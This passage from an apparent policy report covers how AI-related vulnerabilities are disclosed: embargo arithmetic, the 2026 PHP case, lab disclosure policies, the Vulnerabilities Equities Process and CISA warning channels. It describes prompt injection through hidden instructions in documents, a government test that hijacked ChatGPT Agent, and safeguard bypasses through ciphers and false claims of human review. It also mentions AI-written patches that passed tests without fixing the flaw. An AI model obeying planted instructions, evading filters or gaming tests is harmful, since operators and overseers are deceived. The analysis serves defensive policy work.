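| 45 days | 9% | 59% |
| 60 days | 11% | 70% |
| 90 days | 16% | 83% |

A 90-day embargo will probably hold at the lower rate and probably fail at the higher rate, where even a 30-day embargo has close to an even chance of failing.

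It doesn't follow that 30 days is better, because the developer may not be ready. Suppose it would take 60 days at its normal pace, and count the days on which an attacker knows of the flaw and no patch exists. If everyone who rediscovers the flaw is an attacker, the expected number of such days before a patch on day T is

T − (1 − e^(−rT))/r.

With r at 2 percent, a 60-day repair in secret leaves users exposed for about 25 days on average. If a 30-day deadline makes the developer finish in 30 days, average exposure falls to about 7 days. If the developer misses the deadline and still takes 60 days, the finder's publication makes exposure certain for the last 30 days, which raises the average to about 37. The deadline therefore reduces expected exposure only if the developer has at least a 41 percent chance of meeting it. With r at 0.2 percent, average exposure is about 3 days for the secret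 repair, 1 day if the developer meets the deadline and 31 days if it doesn't, so the developer would need a 91 percent chance of meeting it.

So faster rediscovery justifies shorter deadlines, provided that developers can respond. The true thresholds are higher than these, because far more attackers learn of a flaw from a publication than from one rediscovery. Some of the developers Project Zero consulted warned that a company unable to meet a deadline might stop trying, which is partly why Project Zero is phasing in its change.

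AI may not speed up repairs as much as it speeds up discovery. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models of mid-2026 write patches for six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without breaking something else, and their patches sometimes passed the tests without fixing the cause. Writing the patch may not be the slow part, either. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, take hours to days to assess each report but can usually fix a confirmed flaw quickly.

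### Whether AI has raised the rate of rediscovery

Anthropic reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" but gives no number. Stenberg sees duplicate reports at curl because several people run the same tools. Both suggest a higher rediscovery rate r, but neither shows whether it is nearer 0.2 or 2 percent.

A result from the security company Echo seems to suggest the opposite. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects with the same method. They found 121 distinct potential issues, of which only one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and the remaining 100 by a single model each.

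The overlap looks larger when counted by finding rather than by issue. The three models made 143 findings in total (100 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 1), and 43 of them, about 30 percent, were issues that at least one other model also found. The searches cost between $22 and $303 per model, so a patient attacker could afford to run many. Still, these were potential issues, many of them minor, and the study measured overlap between searches rather than a daily rate of rediscovery.

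A hint can raise the chance of rediscovery sharply. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. The rate r is then no longer constant. Suppose a flaw stays secret for 80 days at 0.2 percent a day, and a rumour then raises the rate to 20 percent for the last ten days. The chance of rediscovery over the whole embargo is

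1 − e^(−(80 × 0.002 + 10 × 0.2)) ≈ 0.88, or 88 percent,

compared with 16 percent if nobody had talked. In this example the rumour matters much more than the length of the embargo.

That casts doubt on one of Project Zero's own experiments. In July, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would name the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. The team wanted fixes to move sooner through the chain of companies that build on one another's code. An operator could use the notice to prepare for an update, but an attacker with an AI agent now learns where to search.

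### How the PHP embargo broke

The PHP flaws of 2026 show most of these pressures in one case. AI discovered these vulnerabilities in ordinary software, and they could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the security company Calif with finding a critical flaw using one of OpenAI's models. According to *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026), Calif reported it on 11 August. Another company, Wiz, reported it independently 13 days later. On 18 September, OpenAI reported the same underlying fault and further ways to attack it.

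Information about the PHP flaws came out in stages. A researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, and that night a team at the software supplier Chainguard found the same bugs with a leading AI model. The flaws' CVE identifiers leaked on 20 October. PHP's maintainers brought their release forward by a day, and half an hour later Calif posted a demonstration video by mistake.

The next morning Chainguard published repaired software more than six hours before the agreed time, using the patch it had received under embargo. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attacks had already begun, so coordinated disclosure no longer applied. The PHP Foundation called this a unilateral breach and said its team had found no working public exploit. Both claims may have been accurate, since attackers don't need a public exploit. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*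 (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out. But Chainguard protected its own customers while increasing the risk to everyone whose supplier was still preparing the update.

The release came 71 days after Calif's report. A strict 30-day deadline would have made the flaw public on 10 September, and a 60-day deadline would have done so on 10 October, about a week before the attempt that Amazon recorded. The maintainers might have worked faster with less time. If not, a large part of the web would have been open to attack for weeks. InfoQ reports that even on the day of the release, operators were still working out whether they ran PHP.

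### Reports about what a model does

These arrangements cover only some AI vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in its own products, but excludes jailbreaks and other unwanted model behaviour and sends those reports to separate channels. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* directs jailbreak reports to a different address. Both companies accept such reports, but reporters can't count on the usual steps. For example, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, but the policy containing that aim does not cover jailbreaks.

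The company that sells the water utility's assistant might treat the hidden instruction as a security flaw, while the laboratory behind the model might treat it as a question of model behaviour. Even a laboratory that called it a security flaw might not assign it an identifier. OpenAI, for example, generally assigns none to flaws on its own servers.

The finder may not be free to warn the utility directly either. In its bug bounty terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell any third party about a flaw until they have its written confirmation. This is a normal way to protect an embargo, but the terms set no deadline for that confirmation, and a utility counts as a third party even though it could switch off the affected function in an afternoon.

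Finders also worry about being sued or prosecuted, because testing someone else's system can break American anti-hacking law. A safe harbor is a developer's promise to treat good-faith research as authorised. CISA and its partners offer sample wording in which the supplier promises not to take legal action and, if a third party does, to make it known that the research was authorised.

Such a promise has limits that matter more for AI. It covers only research that follows the supplier's policy, so someone who tests jailbreaks may be unprotected if the policy excludes jailbreaks. It also binds only the company that makes it. The assistant's vendor can't promise anything on behalf of the laboratory, which might close the researcher's account without taking legal action. On the platform HackerOne, the entry for a disclosure programme that Anthropic has since closed offered a general safe harbor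 but left the separate field for AI research blank. A cautious researcher might read the blank field as a refusal, although it isn't one. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper that FLARE-AI draws on, called for safe harbors that cover AI flaws much more broadly.

### One flaw, several developers

Since at least 2008, coordinators have handled flaws in ordinary software that many companies must fix. That year, the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Kaminsky and Moussouris, then at Microsoft, gathered the affected companies, which released patches designed not to reveal the flaw, but a security company accidentally published the details 13 days later. CISA now offers to coordinate such cases, and its platform lets suppliers and finders work together and publish at the same time. Gold Eagle, which takes in AI-discovered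 flaws, does not replace that service, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

When the same hidden sentence fools models from several laboratories, no coordinator has a clear duty to bring the laboratories together. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that model developers need a process for telling one another about significant risks and mitigations. In a newer policy, Anthropic makes a similar commitment for flaws that affect many projects at once, promising to try to give every maintainer what it needs before publication. But that policy covers software flaws that Claude finds, not weaknesses that Claude shares with competing models.

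CISA could coordinate the disclosure, and a finder could ask it to. It would have to decide when to publish if some laboratories' fixes worked less well than others'. Kaminsky's group did not face this question because the companies involved could all repair their products and release the patches together. With an AI vulnerability, one laboratory might reduce the hidden instruction's success rate to once in 500 tries while another manages only once in 60. A common publication date would then expose the slower laboratory's customers, and waiting for that laboratory could delay publication indefinitely.

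### What to publish when no fix exists

A disclosure deadline can pass before a reliable fix exists, and for prompt injection it usually will. CISA and its partners accept a change of settings or an added security control as a remedy, and ask suppliers to publish such steps within the promised time. Project Zero will no longer make its deadline depend on whether a flaw counts as fixed, partly because more developers are trying measures other than patches, such as temporarily disabling the vulnerable code.

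A useful advisory about the utility's assistant might be three sentences long. It would name the product, warn that text hidden in a document can make the assistant mark inspections as closed, and tell customers to turn that function off and check recent closures. The finder could leave out the exact wording of the attack, but this would offer little protection because anyone who reads the warning could write a similar instruction in minutes.

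Publication is still worthwhile here because the utility can remove the danger as quickly as an attacker can exploit it. The hospital's advice system is a harder case. If a certain phrasing makes it recommend a dangerous dose, and doctors rely on it all day, the hospital may be unable to turn off any part of it safely. A private warning to the hospitals that use the system, with advice to have a pharmacist check every dose, would then protect patients better than an immediate public notice, although the warning could not stay private for long.

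### Telling some operators first

Warning selected organisations during an embargo gives them time to prepare, but each of them might leak. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10 percent for ten recipients, 39 percent for 50 and over 99 percent for 500. CISA and its partners also warn that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

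A large bank on the early-warning list can protect itself before a flaw is widely known. If the details leak, the damage falls mainly on organisations that were never told, such as a utility with two technicians.

Anthropic faced this objection over Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026. The project gave about 50 large companies and operators of critical digital infrastructure early access to Anthropic's Mythos model so that they could find flaws before attackers did. Quartz (2026) reports that lawmakers and others complained that limits on sharing the findings disadvantaged smaller organisations. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Anthropic relaxed the rules in May, and partners can now share findings with outsiders, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can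 now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Small operators still benefit only if a partner thinks to tell them.

Telling a few organisations early does the most good when they can protect many others. During the PHP embargo, OpenAI worked with Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, to prepare defences before the announcement. A company that filters malicious requests can protect thousands of operators without telling them what the flaw is. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that under the plan OpenAI drew from this case, the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

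The nearest equivalent for the water utility is the company that sells the assistant. If the laboratory or the researcher warned that company early, it could switch off automatic closing for all its customers at once, and only one more organisation would know about the vulnerability. The utility would still need to know soon, so it could check its pumps.

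## How government decides what to release

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Operators that rely on this cryptography did not learn which algorithms were affected.

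AI models discovered these vulnerabilities, but the weaknesses are in mathematics much older than the models, not in AI itself. An agency still faces a similar choice when it learns that a bank's chatbot is unsafe. It can tell the developer, warn the operators or keep the flaw to itself.

### How agencies learn of flaws

Agencies find some flaws themselves and hear of others from companies and researchers. CAISI tests AI models, and the NSA looks for flaws in the software that foreign targets use. Intelligence agencies can also learn of flaws by watching foreign hackers. A developer may give an agency access to a model before customers get it.

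How an agency learned of a flaw affects what it can release. If a researcher reported the flaw in the water utility's assistant to CISA, the researcher and CISA would both expect an advisory eventually. If the NSA saw a foreign service preparing to use the flaw, an advisory might reveal how the NSA was watching. If CAISI found the flaw while testing a model under an agreement with the laboratory, CAISI might need the laboratory's consent to tell anyone else.

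### What joint testing passed on

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of tests for AI vulnerabilities by CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI's engineers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's other defences at first seemed to make the flaws useless, but the engineers then combined the flaws with a prompt that hijacked the agent, and the whole attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day.

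The British institute focused on safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. At Anthropic, both institutes attacked the filters around Claude and got past them with methods such as hiding requests in ciphers and falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content.

The developers received working attacks, and the public later received a general description. Neither company's account mentions a separate warning to operators. For most of these flaws, a warning would hardly have mattered, since a hospital, for example, can do nothing about a biological-weapons filter. OpenAI also runs ChatGPT Agent on its own servers, so its repair protected every customer at once. But a bank whose staff had used the agent before the repair would have needed a warning to know to check its accounts for strange logins.

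The same approach would work less well for the water utility. If CAISI found that a laboratory's model obeyed hidden instructions, it would tell the laboratory, but the small company that sells the assistant might not find out.

CAISI published much more about the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In an evaluation released the same month, it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Operators could act on that result immediately by choosing another model. CAISI had political reasons to publicise a Chinese competitor's weaknesses, but publication was also fairly safe because an average across many tests is of little use to an attacker.

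The public relies largely on companies and agencies to choose what to disclose about American models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

### Early access under the June 2026 order

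Section 3 of the White House's Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a broader system of early access. It has a compulsory part for the agencies and a voluntary part for developers.

The agencies must develop a classified process for benchmarking how capable a model is at cyber operations, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA and several White House and defence officials. Agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", the same phrase that limits sharing in the AI Action Plan. The order does not list operators among the recipients.

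Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get access, not at public release. If a developer used all 30 days and then gave its partners another 30 before public release, the water utility would get the model 60 days after the government did.

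During that time, partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The order gives the security of critical infrastructure as one reason for choosing partners early, but sets no selection criteria. A large bank with its own security researchers is a more obvious candidate than a utility with two technicians.

Section 3 is mainly about AI-discovered vulnerabilities. The benchmark measures what a model can do to other software, not how easily someone can hijack the model. Testers with a month's access might still find AI vulnerabilities, and the Congressional Research Service expects that the review could reveal some earlier. But Section 3 doesn't require agencies to tell operators about them, and the government's access is subject to nondisclosure requirements. Depending on how the agencies and developers write those terms, a tester who found that a model obeyed hidden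 instructions might need the developer's permission to warn prospective buyers.

The order also rules out using Section 3 to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, the definition of a covered model is narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which may make other developers more willing to volunteer. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Section 2(d) created, does not change this process, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

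### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

American agencies use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), to decide whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for espionage, law enforcement or cyber operations. It dates from 2010 but was little known until April 2014, when researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from web servers. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). The NSA denied this.

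The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, which the White House published in November 2017, sets the rules for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. It favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. It applies to newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and a disputed case goes through seven steps.

1. Submission: the agency that learned of the flaw sends it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
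2. Notice: the secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day.
3. Reply: those agencies have five business days to declare an interest and to accept or dispute the recommendation.
4. Discussion: if they disagree, their experts have seven business days to reach a consensus or set out the options.
5. Decision: the Equities Review Board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote.
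6. Appeal: an agency that objects can take the matter to the National Security Council.
7. Follow-up: if the decision is to disclose, the vendor should hear within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

Without an appeal, these periods add up to 20 business days, or about four weeks, plus any wait for the board's monthly meeting.

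The board has ten members: the Departments of Defense, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA takes part through the Department of Defense. The Department of Health and Human Services, which is responsible for hospitals, and the Environmental Protection Agency, which is responsible for water, have no permanent seat. They can join a discussion if they have been told about the flaw and show an interest in it.

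The board weighs four groups of interests. Defensive considerations include how widely people use the product, how much harm an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether users would install a patch. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, taking into account whether another method could achieve the same result. It also considers relations with industry and with other countries. Operators' safety is one of the defensive considerations, but operators do not take part in assessing them.

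The board can also choose something between disclosure and secrecy. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, tell allied governments in secret or inform the vendor indirectly. It can also advise certain organisations on mitigation without revealing the flaw. This would suit the water utility, which only needs to know what to switch off.

Some flaws never reach the board. The charter exempts those that researchers or incident responders find and intend to disclose quickly. It also makes exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with foreign or private partners, such as nondisclosure agreements. The agency involved keeps its own record of these flaws and reports them to the board's chair. The details of the exceptions are in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot judge how much they cover.

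Even when the government decides to disclose a flaw, operators may not hear about it. Sauter (2017), in *Document*, described the charter as setting out how the government will "alert private companies" to flaws, but these companies are normally the product's makers. A bank or hospital that uses the product still depends on the maker to issue an advisory.

The public knows little about the results of the government's reviews. In its first public count, for 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 vulnerabilities, ten of which it had withheld after an earlier review. It did not reveal how many it was still withholding.

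### Whether an AI flaw falls within the process

The charter's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include a flaw in a hosted AI model. It covers exploitable weaknesses in an information system or its components, wherever the system runs. The flaw in the water utility's assistant would qualify, because an attacker could use it to falsify the maintenance records.

It is less certain whether the charter covers jailbreaks. The charter excludes the misuse of available features to make a device do something non-standard, and the discovery that a system has no security features by design. If a patient uses a jailbreak to make a hospital's advice system recommend a dangerous dose, a government lawyer could call that misuse of an ordinary feature, conversation. Another lawyer could answer that the developer's filters are security features and that the jailbreak defeats them. The second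 argument is more convincing if the jailbreak also lets the patient read other people's records or run commands than if it only produces bad advice.

Many AI vulnerabilities would also stay out of the VEP because its charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it. If a laboratory told CAISI that its own model obeyed hidden instructions, the board would have nothing to decide, even if no operator had heard of the problem. Flaws that CAISI finds and promptly reports to a developer would probably fall under the exemption for quick disclosure. The board would mainly review flaws that intelligence agencies discover and developers don't know about, such as a backdoor in a foreign model.

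The 2017 charter contains no rules specific to AI models. Executive Order 14306 opened existing procedures to AI software vulnerabilities. Those procedures could include the VEP, but the order does not name it. In September 2026, Jason Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* that the VEP must change because AI will uncover so many flaws. Daniel helped run the VEP as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. They are concerned with vulnerabilities that AI discovers and the government might keep for offensive use, not with weaknesses in AI products.

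### Keeping a flaw secret, and who bears the risk

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out, defended keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that agencies need such flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". An agency that uses a flaw to watch a foreign hacking group might learn that the group is preparing to attack American hospitals and warn them. Disclosing the flaw would have ended that surveillance, because the group would have installed the patch too.

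This argument is strongest when nobody else is likely to find the flaw. In 2017 the RAND Corporation studied a collection of more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of them within a year. At that rate, an annual review is reasonable. AI may have made rediscovery much faster. At a constant 0.2 percent a day, the lower of the two rates used earlier to compare embargoes, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within a year is

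1 − e^(−365 × 0.002) ≈ 0.52, or 52 percent.

At 2 percent a day it is over 99 percent. If AI has raised the rate to even the lower of these, a yearly review is too slow.

A flaw can also get out because the government loses control of it. When the charter came out, The Washington Times (2017) noted that agencies had lost control of classified hacking tools, which others had used in large attacks. The best-known tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had used for years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. The NSA was not solely to blame, because the trusts could have installed the patch, but earlier disclosure would have given them years to do so instead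 of two months.

When the government keeps a flaw secret, the agency gains intelligence, but a hospital that has never heard of the flaw risks having to cancel operations. The defensive agencies on the board may argue for the hospital, but they cannot ask it how long patching would take without revealing that a flaw exists.

An agency cannot rely for long on a flaw in a hosted AI model, because the laboratory may remove it by accident in its next update. This weakens the case for keeping the flaw secret. A flaw in a model that people download is more useful for espionage because old copies may stay in use for years, which also makes it more dangerous to the operators who run them.

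### Classified warnings and uncleared operators

An agency that decides to warn operators may still have to keep most of the warning secret. Intelligence agencies classify a finding partly to protect its source. If the NSA learned of the hidden instruction by reading a foreign service's messages, a detailed warning could lead that service to change how it communicates.

An agency can brief operators' staff who hold security clearances. In 2013, President Obama ordered the Department of Homeland Security to speed up clearances for staff at critical infrastructure companies. The 2015 Act also requires procedures for sharing classified threat indicators with cleared people outside government. A large bank may have several cleared employees. The water utility would need to get one of its two technicians cleared, which can take months. That technician would still need a secure place to hear the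 briefing.

A clearance also doesn't let its holder pass on what they hear. A cleared bank executive who learned that a chatbot was unsafe could not tell an uncleared engineer why. The executive could order the engineer to switch it off, but other staff would probably ask for the reason, especially if the chatbot handled thousands of customers a day.

The usual solution is an unclassified summary. Intelligence agencies call one form of it a tearline, after the line on a report below which the text is safe to share more widely. A summary could leave out the foreign service and the intercepted messages and still give the utility all the information it needs to turn off automatic closing.

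Summaries are less useful when the agency also has to hide which product is at fault, because they can then give only general advice, which a busy technician has no reason to follow right away. Naming the product would help, but it would also give attackers a hint.

For findings from CAISI's tests of commercial products, the main barrier to release is more likely to be a nondisclosure agreement than classification. Declassifying a finding would not end the agency's obligation to the developer. But the agreement could, for example, let CAISI warn operators if the developer neither repaired a serious flaw nor told its customers about it within a set time.

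### The December 2026 cryptography case

The cryptographic weaknesses raised most of these problems at once, although they have nothing to do with the security of AI systems. Anthropic and OpenAI say they discovered the weaknesses "in recent months" and promptly told the US government, but they have not published exact dates. The two companies and the government could then start to protect their own systems, while ordinary operators could not respond because they did not know about the weaknesses.

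On 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The timing made the next announcement harder to understand.

On 2 December, the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement the same day that the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move.

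The NSA also published guidance on which encryption methods to find and remove. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), these included some widely used to secure websites and sign software, but the NSA did not say that anyone had broken them. For systems that cannot yet change, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The guidance gave owners of national security systems clear instructions, and a bank could follow it too, but the bank could not tell which of its systems were most at risk.

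On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms. British operators now knew that the discovery was separate from the lattice research, but they still had to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. The NCSC also published *Cryptographic agility* (2026), which urged organisations to keep pace with faster changes in cryptography.

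NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued a short statement late the same day. Soghoian notes that the statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. NIST did promise a faster timetable for retiring older standards, which operators can plan around once it is published.

Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses were mathematical, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They also said they were moving the migration of their own systems, previously planned for several years out, to the first half of 2027. An operator could infer from that date how seriously the companies took the problem, but still could not check its own systems for the affected algorithms.

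Some organisations knew more, including the internet company Cloudflare. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that it had received a briefing but could not yet share all the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods of securing web connections, was affected (post reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Briefing Cloudflare early made sense, as it had during the PHP embargo, but its customers then had to act on a hint from Prince.

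Other hints soon followed. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a non-quantum attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' technical sense. Neither had official confirmation. If they were right, secrecy had already failed to hide where an attacker should look; otherwise, operators might rush to replace the wrong systems first.

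The message also changed as it spread. The NSA had described the AI companies' discoveries as a threat alongside existing concerns about quantum computers. gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told industrial operators that quantum computing had arrived, which the NSA had not claimed. An operator that read only this article could easily have missed that the new information came from AI.

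The government has good reasons to withhold the details. A flaw in mathematics has no quick patch, and replacing an algorithm across an industry takes years, so a published method could help attackers long before most operators were safe. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Operators also don't need the details to know the remedy, since the post-quantum standards are public. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly.

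Anthropic was much more open about earlier weaknesses found by AI. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details put no operator at risk.

Soghoian worries that without solid information, operators will rush to change algorithms and take down important systems. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. If the agency did, operators lost years in which they could have changed algorithms at a normal pace.

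The VEP might not have settled that question either. Soghoian thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The charter requires agencies to report flaws in any cryptographic function that the NSA has certified or approved, and the NSA must then submit them to the process. But that rule suits a faulty product better than a weakness in an algorithm that thousands of products share, for which no single vendor could receive the disclosure.

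The water utility's web browser will probably get new algorithms through automatic updates, but its pump controllers may have to wait for new software from their maker, and then for the next shutdown. If the technicians knew which algorithm was weak, they could ask the maker whether the controllers used it. For now, they can only ask when the maker plans to replace all the older algorithms.

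## The government channels that carry warnings to operators

Suppose CISA learns that hidden text can make the water utility's assistant close pump inspections, and decides to warn utilities. It could publish an advisory, pass the warning to the water sector's ISAC or email a group of companies it works with. Each channel reaches different people, and most were designed for flaws in ordinary software. The newest, Gold Eagle, handles flaws that AI has discovered, which may not involve the AI that a utility uses.

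### CISA's advisories

A CISA advisory often begins with a report from a researcher or a company. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency checks the report, assesses the risk with the vendor and works with the vendor on a patch or other mitigation. After users have had time to apply it, CISA publishes a CVE record and an advisory. CISA lists AI among the technologies the programme covers, alongside medical devices and industrial control systems, so a researcher could report the flaw in the assistant through this programme.

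If the vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish the flaw 45 days after it first tried to make contact, even if there is no patch. Reports that reach CISA this way do not go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so the researcher need not worry that intelligence agencies will vote to keep the flaw secret for their own use.

CISA can get help with testing. The Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), slides from an electric-vehicle charging group, describes a laboratory that can check a patch or workaround when the vendor or researcher stops cooperating. This works for a charger or pump controller, which a laboratory can buy and keep. But to test the assistant, the laboratory would need an account with the vendor, and the model might change between tests.

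Anyone can read the finished advisory. CISA also publishes machine-readable versions, which software can check against a list of the products an operator uses. CISA publishes advisories for industrial control systems in a separate series, and these mostly repeat mitigations that vendors have published. The utility's technicians may watch that series for advisories about their pump controllers and miss a warning about the assistant, because CISA would probably class the assistant as ordinary office software.

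Until September 2026, CISA also published a weekly bulletin of newly recorded vulnerabilities. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agency chose to end it on 28 September, after directing federal agencies to rank flaws by the risk they pose in practice. According to *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026), CISA wanted to help companies sort through an "AI-fueled avalanche of bug reports".

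A small utility with two technicians probably loses little, because NIST processed about 800 records a week in 2025 and nobody there could read a list that long. But a flaw in a small company's AI product now has one fewer place to appear, and NIST may not analyse it either.

### The catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists only flaws that attackers have already used. A flaw also needs a CVE identifier and a clear remedy, which can be a patch or an instruction to stop using the product. The catalogue is public, and many operators use it to decide what to patch first.

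CISA can set short deadlines for civilian federal agencies to deal with exploited flaws. After the PHP flaws became public in October 2026, it gave agencies until Thursday 29 October to act, as DiMolfetta reported in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (2026). That was eight days after the patches came out. A private hospital with the same software had no deadline, but it could treat the federal one as a sign of urgency.

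The catalogue already includsome AI vulnerabilities. In May 2025, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, that let anyone run code on the server without logging in. Langflow's makers could fix it in a new version, like any other software flaw. CISA could list the weakness in the utility's assistant only after somebody had used it in an attack, and by then the first false inspection records would already exist.

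### Automated indicator feeds

A feed of threat indicators can reach an operator much faster than an advisory because it is mostly automated. The 2015 Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to run such an exchange with federal agencies and private firms. In CISA's version, Automated Indicator Sharing, a bank under attack can submit the attacker's internet address in a standard format. Other participants receive the address, and their firewalls can block it without anyone reading a message.

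The feed describes attacks, so it rarely helps with a weakness that nobody has used yet. Suppose an attacker planted the hidden instruction in a pump supplier's bulletin. Somebody could share the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, and the utility's mail filter could reject every file with that hash. But the attacker could change the hash by adding one space to the bulletin, then send it again. The technicians also wouldn't learn from the hash that their assistant obeys hidden text.

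Participation has also been weak. The department's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the service fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor stopped supplying them.

### Sector ISACs

An ISAC adds analysts who know the sector. They collect reports from members, government agencies and vendors, pick out what matters to a water utility or a bank, and send it to members with their comments.

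WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) is a typical notice. Published two days after the White House announcement, it contains a short summary, an analyst's note and links to further reading. In the note, WaterISAC tells members that it participates in Gold Eagle and will pass on information relevant to water and wastewater. It also gives an address for members who want to apply to join directly.

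An ISAC could carry a warning about the assistant as easily as one about a pump controller. It would probably be the best existing channel, since its analysts could explain that the danger is the false inspection records and tell members to check their pumps. But the analysts would have to hear about the flaw first, and neither the vendor nor the researcher has any duty to tell them. A utility outside the ISAC would see only the notices it makes public.

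### How far a message may travel

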